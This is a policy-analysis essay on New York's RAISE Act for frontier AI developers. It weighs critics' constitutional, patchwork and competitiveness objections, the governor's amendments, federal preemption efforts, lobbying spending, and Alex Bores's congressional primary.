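Several other critics attacked clauses that had been deleted, perhaps partly because the amendments came late. The Chamber of Progress called the bill "rushed". Bores said developers had seen drafts since 2024, but lawmakers voted on the final wording three days after it appeared.

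Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, made a better argument about responsibility in *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, published on CCIA's policy site, the Disruptive Competition Project. He pointed out that the bill placed every duty on the original developer and none on companies that modify a model or build it into products. Those companies may know more about how people will use the model, and they can remove its safeguards. The final act leaves most of that gap open. But the gap is a reason to add duties for those companies, and Ebers himself favored some duties for developers, including adversarial testing and measures to stop models from helping people make bombs.

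### Compelled speech

NetChoice also raised the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies speak. Hedger wrote that in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about a California law, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit observed that requiring businesses to give opinions on the potential harms of their websites compels speech. He argued that making AI companies describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm raised the same problem.

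The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in New York. Courts also tend to give governments more room to make companies disclose facts about a product than opinions, and a safety plan contains both. A company that lists the tests it ran is reporting facts, but it has to make a judgment when it assesses the chance of a catastrophe.

The governor's changes did not remove this objection and may have strengthened it. The final act consists mostly of disclosure duties, including a requirement that large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Bores did not address the argument in his op-ed or in his interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), and no other reply from him has been found.

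### Would the act make anyone safer?

Bores told Labenz that the main developers had already largely committed to the bill's requirements and in many cases were meeting them. This suggested that complying would cost them little, but it also raised the question of what the bill would achieve. In a statement that the Reason Foundation quoted, he answered that no law required companies to have safety plans, to make them reasonable or to follow them.

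The final act requires large developers to have a plan and follow it, but it no longer requires the plan to be reasonable. A company that wants to cut its safety testing from six months to three can rewrite its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. The race to the bottom that Bores described in his op-ed could therefore continue, though the public could see much of it. In November 2025 he summarized the bill to Tech Brew as "You have to design your own safety plan and stick to it", which describes the final act better than the June bill he was defending.

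An American Enterprise Institute op-ed questioned whether regulating models would help at all. City Journal's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) argued that the real danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons came from access to the materials. It added that training a model to behave well does little to stop a determined criminal, and that leading companies were turning to outside filters, monitoring and human oversight.

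Controlling materials would do little against a cyberattack, and a state can restrict both materials and dangerous help from a model. The point about filters is sound, but the bill allowed companies to use them. It required appropriate safeguards and let developers choose their methods.

The op-ed's writer also asked several AI models to read the bill and estimate how much work it would require of one company. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. These guesses are weak evidence, and the op-ed described the March version of the bill, which included audits and percentage fines. Still, they do not suggest a crushing burden. At an assumed $200 an hour, even 2,810 hours would cost about $560,000, less than 1 percent of the $100 million that a covered company had spent on computing.

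Frazier doubted that the state could enforce the bill well. He thought a $10 million fine might be a minor business expense for a large lab but fatal for a smaller one, and that an understaffed attorney general's office might pursue smaller labs because they had weaker legal teams. The final act spares smaller labs its main fines, but it weakens deterrence further, because the maximum fine for a first violation is now only 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The state's new office and enforcement unit partly address his concern about staffing.

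Salib argued that most of Frazier's criticisms would apply to any law, since every law contains some vague terms and every regulator has limited resources. He did not say the criticisms were false. He was puzzled that writers who accepted that AI could cause mass deaths kept opposing the bills aimed at that danger, including SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He thought critics should reject a bill only if they could describe a better one and had reason to expect it to pass, because otherwise the likely result was a worse law or none.

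Hochul negotiated a clearer law within a year. That counts against Salib's prediction, at least for critics who cared most about precise duties. The law does not help those who wanted strong protection against catastrophe, since Hochul gained much of the clarity by removing the ban on dangerous releases. She was also able to negotiate only because the legislature had passed the bill that Frazier opposed.

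The coalition's complaint about Empire AI is also relevant to safety. The final act exempts universities only for academic research, but it exempts the consortium by name without that limit.

Bores's op-ed offered better evidence of the danger than of the remedy. He cited MIT students without science backgrounds who, in under an hour, used chatbots to identify viruses that could cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them. He also said cybersecurity rules had made New Yorkers' data safer, but his evidence was the attorney general's court victories and settlements rather than figures on breaches.

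Direct evidence about the act will take time. The New York State Senate's text of the final act exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and DIGIT's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2028. DIGIT will get more information than the public, because large developers must also send it, normally every three months, summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

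Bores has since asked for more than disclosure. His February 2026 plan for federal AI policy proposed independent safety testing of powerful models, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). The RAISE Act 2.0 would bring in outside examiners at the state level.

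## Should New York act before Congress, and did the opponents want any rules at all?

Some critics thought New York was the wrong government to regulate frontier models, whatever its rules were. Companies offer the same model across the country, so a developer may have to follow many state laws at once, which critics call a patchwork. Bores agreed that a national law would be better, but he wanted New York to regulate the models until Congress did. He also doubted that his best-funded opponents wanted Congress to act at all.

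### The patchwork objection

In his veto letter for NetChoice, Hedger first objected that AI is sold across state and national borders. He warned that a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws" would be a compliance nightmare and put New York companies at a disadvantage. The claim about disadvantage is doubtful, because a Texas competitor that offered its models in New York would have had the same duties.

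States can create a patchwork even if they pass similar laws because, as Frazier pointed out, their courts may interpret the same requirement differently. On June 3, 2025, when he expected the bill to require yearly audits, he also imagined "state-specific auditors serially appearing at labs' doors". The June 9 text did not require audits, but his point about courts still applied to words such as "reasonable". It applies less to the final act, which has fewer open-ended standards.

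Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers and policy staff worried that one large state could end up regulating the whole country. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the June bill might be unconstitutional for this reason. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long held that this also limits what states can do when Congress has passed no law. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not impose burdens on interstate trade that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Some courts also strike down laws that control business conducted entirely in other states.

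Perault and Ramaswamy noted that the bill's spending threshold counted training anywhere in the world. A company in Seattle or Austin would have to publish information about safety work its staff did there. The bill might cover the company even if it had no New York customers, because another company could build a New York service on its model.

The main precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The Court stressed that farmers could change all their production, separate the pork meant for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AI developers lack these choices. A safety plan describes the whole model, so a company cannot write one for New York alone, and it cannot reliably keep its model out of the state. Many AI products are also free, so companies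 have no price to raise to cover the cost of complying.

This argument is weaker for closed models than for open ones, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse New York customers, even if a few evade the block. The essay also relied heavily on costs to small developers, most of whom the $100 million threshold excluded. It claimed that nothing in the bill strengthened protection against unsafe AI, although it had already quoted the bill's requirement for safeguards against unreasonable risk.

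The governor's changes weakened the constitutional case against the act. Perault and Ramaswamy had said that the possibility of a blocked release threatened small companies more than compliance costs did, and the final act cannot block a release. Most of its duties also repeat California's, so it adds little to the burden on interstate trade. But the same overlap could lead a judge to conclude that the act does little to make New Yorkers safer.

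### Would state laws help China?

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), said state AI laws would slow American progress. According to TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025), the group and its leaders believed this would open "the door for China to win the global race". Hedger said the bill risked giving up American leadership and harming national security.

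The argument works only if the act would delay American models long enough to matter, and neither Hedger nor Leading the Future estimated the delay. Bores told CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", referring to companies' existing voluntary safety commitments. If so, a company that kept its promises would lose little time. But Bores also wanted to stop companies from shortening their safety tests to beat competitors, so he could not consistently say that the law would delay nobody.

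Some safety measures would also help the United States compete. A company that protects its model's parameters from thieves makes it harder for China to obtain the model without paying to develop it. The June bill and the final act both address such thefts, though the final act does so more narrowly.

### Bores's case for acting first

Bores told Tech Brew in November 2025 that a patchwork of state rules was a real problem. He thought a federal bill would be the best solution for many aspects of AI, and that it would be "not good" if 50 states had 50 different rules forever. But he described the states as laboratories for testing policies, where the bad ones fade away and the best may become federal law. He mentioned similar efforts in Illinois, Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado. He said he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

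Bores thought federal lobbyists feared state laws because they assumed states were as slow as Congress to change them. He said that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774, and that the state regularly renews laws, changes them or lets them expire. In October 2025 he had told Transformer that the best version of the act would be federal, but "the optimal version is one that exists". Gounardes said that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag".

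The total number of laws is weak evidence because it counts minor laws along with major ones. Perault and Ramaswamy gave a more relevant figure: in 2024 Congress passed no laws governing AI, while the states enacted more than 100. They argued that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to fill the gap. But their figure supports Bores's claim that waiting for Congress would have meant going without a law for some time.

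New York replaced the text of the act nine months before its duties were due to begin, and the sponsors have since proposed further changes. Revising the law this quickly makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also means companies have to keep learning new rules, which is part of what the critics feared.

Bores's comparison of states to laboratories also involves a tradeoff that he did not discuss. States learn most from each other when they try different rules, but differing rules are harder for companies to follow. A state that copies its neighbor's law reduces the patchwork but provides little new evidence about which rules work.

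### Did New York add to the patchwork?

The final act mostly followed California's law instead of trying a different approach. On the day Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Six months earlier, the same trade group had complained about the bill's burden on startups.

Companies can handle the main remaining differences between the two laws by following the stricter rule. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline, so Hedger's warning about contradictory laws does not apply to incident reporting. But companies may end up using New York's deadline everywhere, which is what Perault and Ramaswamy meant by one state setting national rules.

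RAISE Act 2.0's state-licensed examiners, spending threshold and power to limit computing would undo much of the alignment with California's law. Companies could not meet these requirements just by following California's law, however carefully. If New York passes the bill, Tech:NYC will lose most of its reason for welcoming the 2025 agreement.

### Where federal preemption stands

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation from its 2025 budget law, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November.

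President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions, so the RAISE Act remains law unless a court blocks it or Congress preempts it.

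There is no sign of a federal lawsuit against the RAISE Act as of early December 2026, but the Justice Department has challenged other states' AI laws. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, which the state replaced in May before any court had ruled. In August the department backed xAI's case against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Colorado's experience suggests that a state may weaken its law under pressure even if the federal government never wins in court, although the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

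The more serious threat to New York's act is in Congress. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) described as a 269-page discussion draft. It would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably have suspended most of the RAISE Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

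In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, wrote that it proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The RAISE Act mostly covers risk transparency and incident reporting, and RAISE Act 2.0 would add outside audits. The bill's effect on New York could depend largely on the meaning of "new". If it covers only requirements that states add later, the existing act would remain in force but the proposed audits would be barred. If it covers anything beyond the federal requirements, New York's shorter reporting deadline might be barred as well.

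On November 19, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Bores holds a similar position. In The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), an interview with a group of journalists that May, he said most AI regulation should be federal, but that states should "in most cases" be able to pass stronger rules. A floor would guarantee minimum protection everywhere, but states could still add different requirements above it, so the patchwork would remain. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective.

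Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances of a federal law that sets minimum standards. Support for a federal law goes beyond the technology industry. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). But Congress has not passed one, and EconoTimes reported that large developers must register with New York by January 1. Bores said the states would have to go first, and that has been true for the year and a half since the legislature passed his bill.

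### Money in Albany

In 2025, the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York. Transformer found that one contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organizing online petitions.

The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times. In some Facebook ads, it called the act bad for startups and gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. In ads on X, it warned that overregulation could eliminate thousands of technology jobs in New York. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since his social media bill two years earlier.

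In October 2025, Bores said the venture firms that had declined to exchange edits were spending money because they had "lost the substantive debate". He compared them to tobacco and oil companies and said their money had "drowned out" the discussion. The governor later accepted several of the critics' main points, including the revenue threshold and the removal of the release ban. Bores told the Editorial Board that her edits "did significantly water down the bill". When the journalists asked whether she had feared the industry's money, he said that was a question for her. No public evidence shows whether lobbying, the critics' arguments or the wish to match California did most to change her mind.

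### The congressional primary

Bores ran in 2026 for an open seat in Congress representing part of Manhattan. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, announced in November 2025 that he would be its first target. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the group spent more than $7.6 million against him. The headline of an op-ed Bores wrote a week before the vote, listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), put the figure at $10 million. He told the Editorial Board that the group had pledged at least that much.

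Bores's supporters also spent heavily. Janssen (2026) reported in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY* that Public First Action, a group that received $20 million from Anthropic, spent $10 million on the race. Leading the Future claimed that Anthropic and its allies had spent $21 million through five super PACs and had started the spending war. That total is disputed, but Public First Action alone spent more than Leading the Future. Bores said his supporters had come in to "equalize" the spending, but his complaint about money drowning out debate applies better to the lobbying in Albany than to this election.

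Voters may not have learned much about AI policy from the campaign. Nicole Gelinas, one of the interviewers, told Bores that she received several text messages a day and a flyer on most days "telling me what a terrible person you are". On his side, the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded by teachers' unions and progressive groups, bought $250,000 of advertising. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) quotes one advertisement, which focused on money in politics rather than explaining the RAISE Act and said that "AI oligarchs" were spending millions to buy the seat.

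Bores lost the primary on June 23. Outside spending in the race passed $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. The result is poor evidence about public support for the act because the field was crowded, the retiring congressman had endorsed a rival, Micah Lasher, and voters were weighing many other issues.

Bores had predicted that his defeat would frighten other politicians away from regulating AI, but it did not deter everyone. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later. By September, Bores said, seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since his election, and 16 members of Congress had done so in a single week after a resignation at Anthropic. All of them were Democrats.

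That month he and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. It had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores wants it to help groups already trusted by Democrats to develop their own AI policies and agree on a few shared aims. It plans to work through existing organizations in 11 battleground states because it cannot match Leading the Future's spending.

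### Did the opponents want no regulation?

Bores told Gioino that the opposition to the RAISE Act "was always the same", a small part of Silicon Valley that wanted no AI regulation at all. This is wrong about many of the critics. Anthropic's Jack Clark wanted a national transparency rule, Martin Ebers supported some duties for developers, and Frazier called for federal regulation based partly on technical standards and auditing.

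Even Andreessen Horowitz proposed some rules. Perault and Ramaswamy wanted states to punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and discrimination, and Congress to govern the national market. They said a proposed New York law on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals would raise no constitutional problem. Perault had also suggested a basic fact sheet for models. Leading the Future told Janssen that it wanted a national framework and that it was "flat wrong" to say it opposed regulation.

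These proposals do not resolve the disagreement with Bores. Punishing someone who uses AI for fraud does not require a developer to test a model before releasing it, and a fact sheet does not require the developer to make the model safer. Bores would have been more accurate to say that Andreessen Horowitz opposed state laws requiring developers to prevent catastrophes, which a company can do without opposing every rule.

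Bores told the Editorial Board that his opponents' "actions belie what they say". He argued that anyone who truly wanted a national framework would support him, since his platform included one. But Leading the Future could want a national law and still have good reason to oppose his version, because it would generally let states add stronger rules, and the group objected to having different rules in each state.

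Bores has somewhat better evidence in OpenAI's record. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to regulate AI in May 2023, but told senators two years later that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Opposing an approval requirement is different from opposing disclosure or safety plans, and the RAISE Act never required approval. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future were also not a statement of OpenAI's policy.

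The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some industry groups opposed the Great American AI Act, even though it would have paused state rules on model development for three years. That fits Bores's suspicion, but labor and civil society groups also opposed the bill, and an industry group could have objected that three years was too short.

Financial interests are a reason to check both sides' claims. Anthropic, like Andreessen Horowitz, has a stake in the outcome, because it funds a group that supports rules Anthropic may find easier to meet than its competitors do. The FRONTIER Act is a more direct test of Leading the Future's position because it combines binding duties for developers with limits on state laws. A group that wants a national framework should be able to support the Act or say which federal duties it would accept instead.
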